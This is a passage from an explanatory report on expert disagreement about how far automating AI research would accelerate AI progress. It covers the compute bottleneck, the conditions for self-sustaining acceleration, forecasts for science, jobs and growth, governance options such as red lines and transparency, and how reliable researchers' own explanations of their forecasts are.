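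Researchers 1 and 5 expected a larger speed-up over longer periods, while Researcher 4 expected a smaller one. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress in less than four months, but thought the next seven years of progress would take about three more years, only two to two and a half times the normal pace. One interviewee's reason for such a slowdown was that once the copies had used up the easy improvements, the gains from better algorithms would shrink without more computing power. Another expected progress to speed up, because the field would probably go through a change as large as the invention of the Transformer within three to ten years. Such a change would encourage exploratory work, which abundant labour speeds up a great deal. Forethought does not say which of the five gave which reason.

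Compressing the calendar also leaves less time for computing power to grow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. If a company makes ten years of progress in four, it gets only four years of growth in computing power, and algorithms have to supply the rest. Suppose computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency normally grows threefold. For overall progress to go *S* times as fast, algorithms must then improve faster by a factor of

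S + (S − 1) × ln 4 / ln 3

For overall AI progress to go 2.5 times as fast, algorithms would have to improve 4.4 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up would require them to improve 21 times as fast. This calculation assumes that better algorithms can fully replace more computing power, a point on which the two sides disagree.

### What a fixed wait does to a project

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows why 900 times the labour might make a project only 1.5 times as fast. If a share *f* of the project's time cannot be shortened and everything else goes *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

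1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

With *s* = 900, a speed-up of 1.5 implies that about 67% of the project's time is fixed, a tenfold speed-up about 10%, and a twentyfold one about 5%. The interviewees did not give these shares, so the figures only illustrate how their answers could differ so much. One may have been thinking of long training runs and another of months of programming.

The exact amount of labour hardly matters once it is large. If the 30 copies of a researcher could not usefully divide the work and only their thinking speed counted, *s* would be 30. A speed-up of 1.5 would still imply a fixed share of about 66%, and a tenfold speed-up a share of 7%. One interviewee, however, doubted that a project could make use of so many workers, because they might spend their time reviewing one another's code.

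The formula also assumes that nobody works while an experiment runs, and that the copies run the same experiments as the original team. The second assumption is more doubtful. If the copies could get the same information from half the experiment time, the project that went 1.5 times as fast would instead go about three times as fast.

### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought's interviewers asked about four ways to do this. The answers below are speed-up factors for the experimental part of a project, except that Researchers 1, 3 and 5 estimated the effect of better allocation on the whole project.

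| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | less than fixing bugs | more than fixing bugs | about the same as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively speeds things up" | hardly any |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

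If the first three gains are independent, they multiply to about 1.6 for Researcher 1, between 40 and 200 for Researcher 3, and less than 1.5 for Researcher 5. Yet Researcher 5 expected ten years of progress in one or two, so that forecast must rest mostly on something else, such as new kinds of research that the copies would make possible.

Interviewees disagree about bugs partly because they define the word differently. On a broad definition, an experiment has a bug if the researcher was confused about the question and realises only afterwards that the result is useless. One interviewee thought avoiding this kind of mistake would save a lot. Coding errors matter less in the largest experiments, because researchers usually find them in smaller trial runs first. These errors are more common in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards.

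Researchers also disagreed about how much the copies could gain by choosing better experiments. One thought that competent people already choose nearly as well as anyone could, since results are noisy and past experiments are a limited guide to new ones. Another suggested that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so the copies could gain a lot by running more of those. AI could also read the entire research literature, which no person can do.

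Smaller experiments could bring the largest gains, because a company with fast programmers could run a great many of them. The objection that some methods work only at large scale applies to training on people's ratings and, according to one researcher, to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't tell from real ones. Even a thousand small tests could all wrongly reject such a method. The copies could reduce this problem by finding the smallest scale at which a test is still informative, though for some methods that scale may be very large.

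The interviewees also disagreed about how much better management would help. One said that companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments. Another thought human organisations waste a lot, with some teams doing work of questionable value and information getting stuck with executives. A company of AI workers might avoid much of this, but the same researcher thought most progress came from exceptional experiments that companies run anyway.

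Some improvements need little computing power. *Fine-tuning*, which adapts an existing model to a particular use, takes a small fraction of a company's computing power, and one interviewee thought a shortage of talent limited it more than a shortage of chips. The copies could also write better prompts and better software for AI agents. A company could organise them into a large bureaucracy that solves problems no single copy could, then train the next model on its collective work. That model would start at the bureaucracy's level of ability, and the company could repeat the process.

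### Whether bigger models need bigger experiments

Computing power also came up in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues and in three of Owen's eight. Some of Field's participants saw it as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. In 16 transcripts, participants doubted such growth for various technical reasons.

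A company can also move computing power into research from serving customers. Participants in ten transcripts described having to choose between these two uses of scarce chips. Participant 10, who used to work at a frontier company, suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, a company would have a strong reason to put its own research first. But it can divert chips from customers only once, and it would lose revenue that pays for new chips.

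Experiments already use most of the computing power that goes into AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into the final training of released models, and the rest into experiments and other training. How much a shortage of computing power would slow research depends on how the needs of experiments change as models grow. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but could if small experiments remained informative. They call the evidence mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might find better ways to do so.

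Algorithms themselves may depend on scale. One analysis that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that algorithmic efficiency in the first stage of training had improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. To show what this could mean, they give an extreme example in which capability depends on algorithms *A* and training computing power *T* as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

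If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, because the company lacks the computing power to use the better algorithms. Then doubling *T* raises capability to 400. In this case, automated researchers would soon run out of useful discoveries unless their company also bought more chips.

A less discouraging explanation for the observed pattern is that researchers looked for methods that suit large models because their companies were making models larger every year. If computing power stopped growing, they might find methods that make better use of the computing power they already have. Past data can't show which explanation is right, because computing power grew the whole time.

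### When a speed-up sustains itself

The 30-copies scenario has a fixed amount of labour, but real AI researchers would produce better AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when progress would keep accelerating even if people stopped adding staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and derive a condition from three *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

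return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. The third factor is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. The remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher must raise effective research effort by at least 15%.

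Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been no more than about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which is 9% per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain, and the researchers think even fourfold is probably too high. The fourfold figure also covers only the engineers' own work, and much of the rest of research effort is computing power.

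A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research. At 9% per point, the product of the three factors is about 0.56. If that value stayed constant and people kept adding staff and chips at a steady rate, the equations imply that algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 1 / (1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times as fast as it would without the loop. If the engineers' true gain was only twofold, it would grow about 1.4 times as fast. Most of the five interviewees expected a larger speedup, but they were imagining full automation.

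Small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, which would lower the threshold from 15% to between 13% and 8%. The bottom of that range is slightly below the estimated 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than before but algorithms are not improving much faster, the return to research has fallen and the threshold has risen.

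The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If the gain had risen to only 1.5-fold over the first ten points and then to fourfold over the last six, each of those last six points would have added slightly more than the threshold requires. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues go a little further and say that gains from newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

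Very little direct evidence shows how research effort responds to better AI. METR (2026) ran a small game, with three players in its main version, to simulate research with much more capable agents. If agents with 17 times the time horizon of February 2026 models tripled researchers' speed, each doubling of the horizon would make research only about 31% faster. The players spent nearly all their time understanding results or checking the agents' work, and had trouble planning enough work to keep the agents busy overnight. So while people still direct the research, their attention may be as scarce as computing power.

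After full automation, returns to research above 1 would be enough to accelerate progress if nothing else got in the way. Chan and colleagues calculate that with returns of 1.2 to 1.9, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But training a leading model can now take three months or more. To keep up such a pace, a company would have to improve existing models without retraining them from the start, or make training much faster. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how far either can go.

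An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half the computing power, reducing the first part's use to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts also have limits of their own. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect these short accelerations, which they call "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving things that are easy to test, such as a program's speed, than at finding a new basic design for models.

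### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In a small forecasting study of the same disagreement, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people experienced in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to at least triple in speed. They defined this as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If computing power kept growing fourfold a year, and algorithms had previously improved threefold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 5.5 times as fast as before.

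The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that the build-up of computing power was unlikely to speed up, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to.

The participants then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in this case, but that figure is the superforecasters' median. The experts' median hardly changed, from 20% to 20.5%. The month-long projects were a good crux between the groups because the gap fell from 12 points to 2.5, although nearly all of that change came from the superforecasters.

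Both groups thought a tripling unlikely even with AI this capable. They may have expected limited computing power or other obstacles to slow progress, but the deadline probably mattered too. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so AI that first met the condition shortly before then would have had to speed up research very quickly. The low figures are much weaker evidence of what such AI could do by 2035.

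When the participants instead assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts among them thought a tripling more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Results from 18 people are only suggestive. METR also warns that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude and that participants may have understood the definition of acceleration differently.

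### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

People on both sides discussed what they would expect to see at a workshop in July 2025. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four possible courses of events from it:

- **Explosion.** AI takes over more and more research and multiplies its productivity by 10, then 100, then 1,000. Faster progress removes each bottleneck soon after it appears.
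- **Fizzle.** AI also takes over more and more research, but the discoveries are too small to keep progress accelerating, and AI's abilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some tasks, such as coding, while progress waits for others that it can't do.
- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

All four could look similar at first, because in each one AI takes over a growing share of today's tasks. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may therefore not settle the argument. For example, if AI is clumsy with a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress may see this as a sign of limited general ability, while someone who expects fast progress may blame the software that connects AI to the computer. And if AI automates many tasks quickly, the first person can reply that those tasks were unusually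 easy to specify and check.

Some of the proposed measures track the speed of research more directly than the share of tasks done by AI does. The most useful is probably how fast companies reduce the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Toner and colleagues rate such measurements of progress as valuable and fairly easy to collect. If AI did more and more of a company's research for several years while the rate of these reductions stayed the same, the company would have hit a bottleneck somewhere. Chan and colleagues describe AI progress in the last few years as rapid but largely steady, although much of the automation is too recent for a long comparison. Another proposed measure is whether researchers keep taking on new kinds of work as AI takes over their old work. If they do, that would support the expanding-pie view.

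These measures would not show whether computing power was the bottleneck. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper version would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If they answered 10% for researchers, 60% for computing power and 100% for both, extra labour alone would add very little, and automated researchers would be held back mostly by a lack of chips. If twice the researchers alone brought 80% more progress, computing power would limit progress much less, at least at today's balance of people and chips.

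Companies could test the objection about scale separately. They could rank several dozen new methods using experiments of a fixed small size, then try all of them in larger and larger models. If the small experiments kept predicting the order correctly, automated researchers could learn a great deal without much more computing power. If the predictions got worse with each increase in size, they would need more computing power as models grew.

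Even a well-run experiment with human teams would probably only double or triple the number of researchers, far less than the 900-fold increase that Forethought's interviewees imagined. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, which would be cheaper. A company could give some teams a hundred times as many agents as others, but the same computing power for experiments, and see how much more they discovered.

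## Effects expected for science, work and power

If AI speeds up its own development, the effects will reach well beyond AI companies. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 talked mostly about dangers. In surveys, larger panels gave numerical forecasts, such as the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, and these were much less alarming.

### Four concerns about automated AI research

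Participants in 18 of the 25 interviews said that automating AI research would make other AI risks worse. Participant 2, a scientist at a frontier company, called it a "superset worry". The reasoning is that better research improves AI at everything, including whatever makes it dangerous. For example, if AI will help criminals break into computer systems, automated research would bring that AI sooner and leave defenders less time to prepare. People who think the other risks are small have less reason to worry about amplifying them. Faster research could also produce better defences, so the argument assumes that people will be slower to put defences in place than to misuse the new systems.

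Participants in 17 interviews feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. At today's pace, a law that takes two years to pass is two years behind AI when it takes effect. If AI progressed ten times as fast, the law would be behind by as much progress as AI now makes in 20 years. At two and a half times today's pace, it would be behind by five years of such progress, so even people who expect computing power to limit progress have some reason to share this concern. Participant 6, another company scientist, thought the change would be gradual and visible, which would give institutions more warning.

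The concentration of power came up in six interviews. Participant 8, who used to work at a frontier company, feared a "winner-take-all" race in which the first organisation to automate AI research permanently controls the technology's future. Automation would widen the leader's advantage by speeding up its research. If a company six months ahead of its rival began doing research ten times as fast, then six months later it would be about five years ahead at today's pace. The lead would grow much less if the rival could copy or steal the results.

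The study's abstract lists power concentration as one of the two most frequent concerns, along with AI progress accelerating behind closed doors. This is hard to reconcile with the count of six in the paper's body.

In another six interviews, participants mentioned people losing their jobs or their relevance. Participant 12, a professor, expected companies to need fewer researchers once AI could improve itself, and said of the researchers, "You become irrelevant." In three interviews, participants worried that companies would compromise safety in a rush to use the new abilities.

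Among Field and colleagues' participants, those who worried least were largely academics, who were also more likely to see major obstacles to automating research. Expecting slower progress and worrying less therefore probably go together, at least in this small group, although the study does not compare participants' concerns with their timelines. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself.

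### Whether companies will keep their best models to themselves

Secrecy would make several of these problems worse, because regulators and rivals can't respond to a system they don't know about. Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release AI that can speed up AI research or keep it for internal use. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected internal use, but in the body the figure is 10 of the 20 who answered clearly. Adding the six mixed answers would bring that to only 16.

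The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competition, which came up in 12 interviews. If a company sells a model that can do AI research, its rivals can buy it and use it to catch up. The choice between using scarce chips for customers and using them for research came up in ten interviews, and security came up in six. Outsiders can misuse a released model or *distil* it, training a cheaper model to imitate its answers. Participant 18, a PhD student, expected companies to avoid this by keeping the original model to themselves and selling cheaper versions they had distilled from it.

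Money was also the main reason for expecting public release. Participants in ten interviews said that companies depend on revenue and investors. Participant 23, who had founded a start-up, said that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and that "holding a model back is expensive". Participants in seven interviews thought governments would step in. Participant 4, a company scientist, imagined the FBI raiding a company that kept such a system to itself, while others expected evaluations, reporting rules and guaranteed access for government agencies. Government access would not necessarily help the public. Participants generally used "internal" to mean withheld from commercial release, so a model could still be internal if a government had it.

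In six interviews, participants said that a company's decision to release its AI would also depend on its culture and business model. Meta, for instance, had a tradition of publishing its models, and a laboratory inside a large technology company may need sales less than an independent one does. Participant 4 also pointed out that AI companies know little about most other fields, so they can gain more by selling AI to people who do. In three interviews, participants suggested that secrecy would fail anyway because employees change jobs, spies steal information and rivals make the same discoveries.

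So far, companies have both released and restricted such systems. Under the study's loose definition, outsiders could already use them in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, which did all the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. But Anthropic had limited its strongest model's ability to do advanced AI research. This resembles the mixed answers more than either simple prediction, because customers get a powerful model with limits on the ability that matters most for automating AI research.

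Participant 24, a forecasting researcher, would treat a growing number of very advanced systems used only inside companies as a sign that AI was about to improve very quickly. Outsiders would have trouble seeing this growth unless companies had to report it.

### Fixed limits or more transparency

Some governance proposals set *red lines*, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when an AI system crosses them. In a statement issued in Beijing, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed the red line that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Field and colleagues asked their study's participants what they thought of red lines, and sometimes of an international treaty based on this one. Opinion was divided, and even supporters saw practical problems.

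It is hard to write a limit that is both clear and relevant. "No self-improvement" names the danger but doesn't specify what counts. Even a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run, might qualify if it makes an AI system faster. A maximum score on a particular test is easy to check, but a dangerous system could score below it and a safe one above it. Participant 24 thought this conflict was inherent, because the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the risk of an intelligence explosion.

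Enforcement would also be difficult. Participant 5, a company scientist, said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that people were following the rules, and others thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. An international agreement would also need governments to take the risk seriously. Participant 12, who is from China, said that people there think an intelligence explosion is years away or impossible, and that Chinese AI companies concentrate on practical products. This is one person's impression, but other participants familiar with Chinese research also reported widespread scepticism.

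Participants also disagreed about timing. Participant 10, formerly at a frontier company, warned that a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Participant 4 expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Participant 8 saw an advantage in a fixed rule, calling it "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule ignores circumstances, but a company can't easily argue its way out of it.

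Transparency had wider support. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures, and the body reports that five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked about it directly. Participants most often suggested mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, more information about internal use, and continued human oversight. People who are unsure how AI will develop can support these measures without deciding which ability is too dangerous. Participant 25, a researcher at a nonprofit, wanted reporting so that people could "make informed decisions as things develop".

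Reporting does not stop a dangerous project by itself, and a company willing to hide that it had crossed a red line could also leave that out of its reports. But a government can hardly enforce a red line without knowing what companies are doing internally, so supporters of fixed limits also have a reason to want transparency.

### How large an effect on society

The LEAP panel has compared AI with earlier technologies on forecaster Nate Silver's scale. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for those of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for those of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10. In the first survey wave, in summer 2025, experts gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least level 8 by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. By spring 2026 the figure was 70%, made up of 35% for level 8, 24% for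 level 9 and 11% for level 10.

Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, while 11% lowered theirs by as much.

These answers show that an expert can expect AGI fairly late and still expect AI to have very large effects before then. The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, yet in the spring wave 53% of the experts who had answered twice thought AI would most likely rank as a technology of the century by 2040, up from 38% of the same experts nine months earlier.

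Most experts (57.5%) and superforecasters (69.8%) expected AI's overall effect in the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Nearly three-quarters of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 58% thought it would help them make difficult decisions. Among the public, 37% thought AI would help people make difficult decisions, and 39% expected people to get worse at making them.

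About two-thirds of experts, and a similar share of the public, expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, as did half of the superforecasters. In an earlier wave, the median expert predicted that the share of adults who use AI for company or emotional support at least daily would rise from 6% to 15% by 2030 and to 30% by 2040. Some panelists may see this use as a substitute for human relationships, though people could also use AI for company without seeing less of their friends.

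### Forecasts for science

LEAP's experts expect scientists to use AI much more, but disagree about how many discoveries will result. The median expert expected the share of physics, materials science and medicine papers that involve AI to grow from 3% in 2022 to 30% in 2030. This forecast covers only adoption, and a paper can use AI without finding anything important.

Forecasts for drugs come closer to measuring results. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040. A quarter expected at least 50%, and another quarter 10% or less. Superforecasters were more optimistic, at 45%, although the two groups' forecasts are similar on most questions, and where they differ, superforecasters usually expect less progress. Drugs need years of trials before sale, so two people who expect equally capable AI may still give very different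 forecasts.

In mathematics, which needs no trials, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the field's hardest unsolved problems, by 2040. A quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Only 23% predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The panel's 2025 forecasts for mathematics therefore look too cautious. This is weaker evidence about its forecasts for drugs, because drug development depends on much more than AI's ability to reason.

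### What economists expect for growth and jobs

Economists expect capable AI to change the economy much less than many AI researchers do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants made one set of forecasts based on everything they believed, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Economists gave an average 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

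The table shows median forecasts for the United States in 2050. The growth figures are annual averages for 2045 to 2049, and the last two columns assume rapid AI progress by 2030.

| Measure | Recent level | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid AI | AI experts, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
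| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of national output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' median growth forecast is below the average of about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. Their main reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to clearly raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs whose benefits would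 outweigh these obstacles.

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. The economists' forecasts put labor force participation at 55% in the rapid scenario and 59.2% in the slow one, and Karger and colleagues apply the 4.2-point difference to about 270 million adults. Strictly speaking, the result is how many more people would neither work nor look for work, and some of them might have left the labor force by choice, for example because they had become richer.

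The same distinction explains why economists expected unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario. People who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so mass job losses could eventually reduce participation in the labor force rather than raise unemployment. AI experts in the survey expected 8% unemployment in 2050 if progress was rapid. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

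The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges of possible outcomes for the rapid scenario, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45% by 2050. Several economists doubted that programs for workers could keep up with such rapid automation. Even so, 72% of economists supported retraining for displaced workers. Only 14% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

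### Why timelines explain so little of the economic disagreement

Economists who expect rapid AI progress make economic forecasts similar to those of economists who expect slow progress. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1% of the total variation in forecasts of economic growth in 2030, while disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

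A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario at least a 20% chance, and another quarter gave it less than 7%. The median economist expected 3.3% annual growth in the rapid scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. By a rough calculation, moving the 13 percentage points between 7% and 20% from moderate to rapid progress raises expected growth by only about 0.1 points, which is why the second figure is so small. An economist who thought rapid progress would bring 20% growth would change their growth forecast far more if their AI timeline changed.

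Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Both accounts could be partly right. The survey's rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one person may have pictured AI that just meets the description while another pictured something far more powerful. The calculation would treat any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The survey also included few people with extreme expectations, and it displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts toward past trends. Only about 3% of the economists and AI experts contacted completed the survey, though the researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and region.

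### What has happened to employment so far

Experts expected companies to hire few beginners well before AI could do most jobs. At the 15 leading technology companies, the share of new hires with no more than a year of experience had fallen from 15% in 2023 to 7%, and in late 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected it to be only 7.8% in 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists thought companies would use AI and contractors instead of junior staff, while others blamed the wider economy. In an earlier survey wave, the median expert had expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued.

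US payroll data fit both the slowdown for beginners and the economists' expectation that total employment would hold up. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million workers from the payroll company ADP. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, this gap was 15%.

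Companies created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from books and courses, which makes up most of what recent graduates know, more easily than knowledge from experience.

Other economists doubt that AI is responsible. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes Harvard's David Deming, who says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release and thinks remote work is a more likely cause. A New York Fed analysis also linked higher unemployment among young graduates to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they accounted for remote work, and that it kept widening through mid-2026. But they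 do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They acknowledge that it partly predates ChatGPT, shrinks when they account for education, and is larger in their data than in national surveys.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) argues that AI is probably not driving the weak job market. Its reason is that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, even though graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is good evidence that something else is hurting young workers, but it does not rule out AI as an additional problem for graduates.

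Canadian data are harder to reconcile with the American payroll records. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study of labour force surveys up to August 2026. The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might replace. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding did fall sharply, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but the study's co-author Tahsin Mehdi thinks companies may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

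Researchers could learn more by comparing firms that use AI with similar firms that do not. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study that found a decline in early-career employment like the American one, but the decline was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If AI had caused the decline directly, firms that used it should have cut junior hiring more than others. The comparison could still miss an effect if firms without AI were also hiring fewer beginners because they expected to adopt it soon.

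## How far the stated reasons can be trusted

Most of what we know about why experts predict different dates for automation comes from their own explanations. These explanations may be wrong, because people do not always know what led them to a judgement. An expert may also describe their reasoning accurately and still make a forecast that turns out wrong. Psychologists have studied the accuracy of self-reports since the 1970s. Some short-range forecasts about AI can now be scored, but none about full automation can.

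### Plausible reasons and real causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers knew what had influenced people's judgements because they had varied it themselves. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

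Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked for a reason usually look for something that would plausibly cause such a judgement, such as the knit of the stockings, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. The answer is then correct only when the real cause is also obvious.

Nisbett and a colleague tested how accurately people report what influenced their judgments. Women read a long file about a job applicant in which the experimenters had varied five details, including her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. For ratings of her intelligence, their reports matched the real effects almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.94). For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14. Other people, who had read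 only a short description of each detail, guessed the effects about as accurately as the readers had reported them. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that such reports are evidence of self-knowledge only if they are more accurate than an outsider's guess.

They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics later objected to some of the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the job-application study found evidence that the readers had access to their own reasoning. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the original article perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but knew of no research programme that continued its experiments.

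### When people can report their thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can accurately report what they are paying attention to while they work, or were paying attention to a moment earlier. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. In one experiment the paper cites, people sorted cards and explained each placement, and their reasons fitted what they had done in all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

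The timing and wording of a question strongly affect how reliable the answer is. People give the most reliable reports when they think aloud or when they are asked about a particular episode right after it. Reports are less reliable when the question comes long after the event or asks about general habits. Hypothetical questions can't draw on memory, because the imagined situation never happened. Ericsson and Simon also warn that people leave out steps that practice has made automatic. For example, an experienced researcher may correctly judge an idea unpromising without being able to say how they know.

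Specific answers are better evidence than general ones. People who merely agree that they broke a problem into smaller goals may be guessing. If they can name the goals, and these fit the way they solved the problem, they very likely remember them.

### Which interview answers to believe

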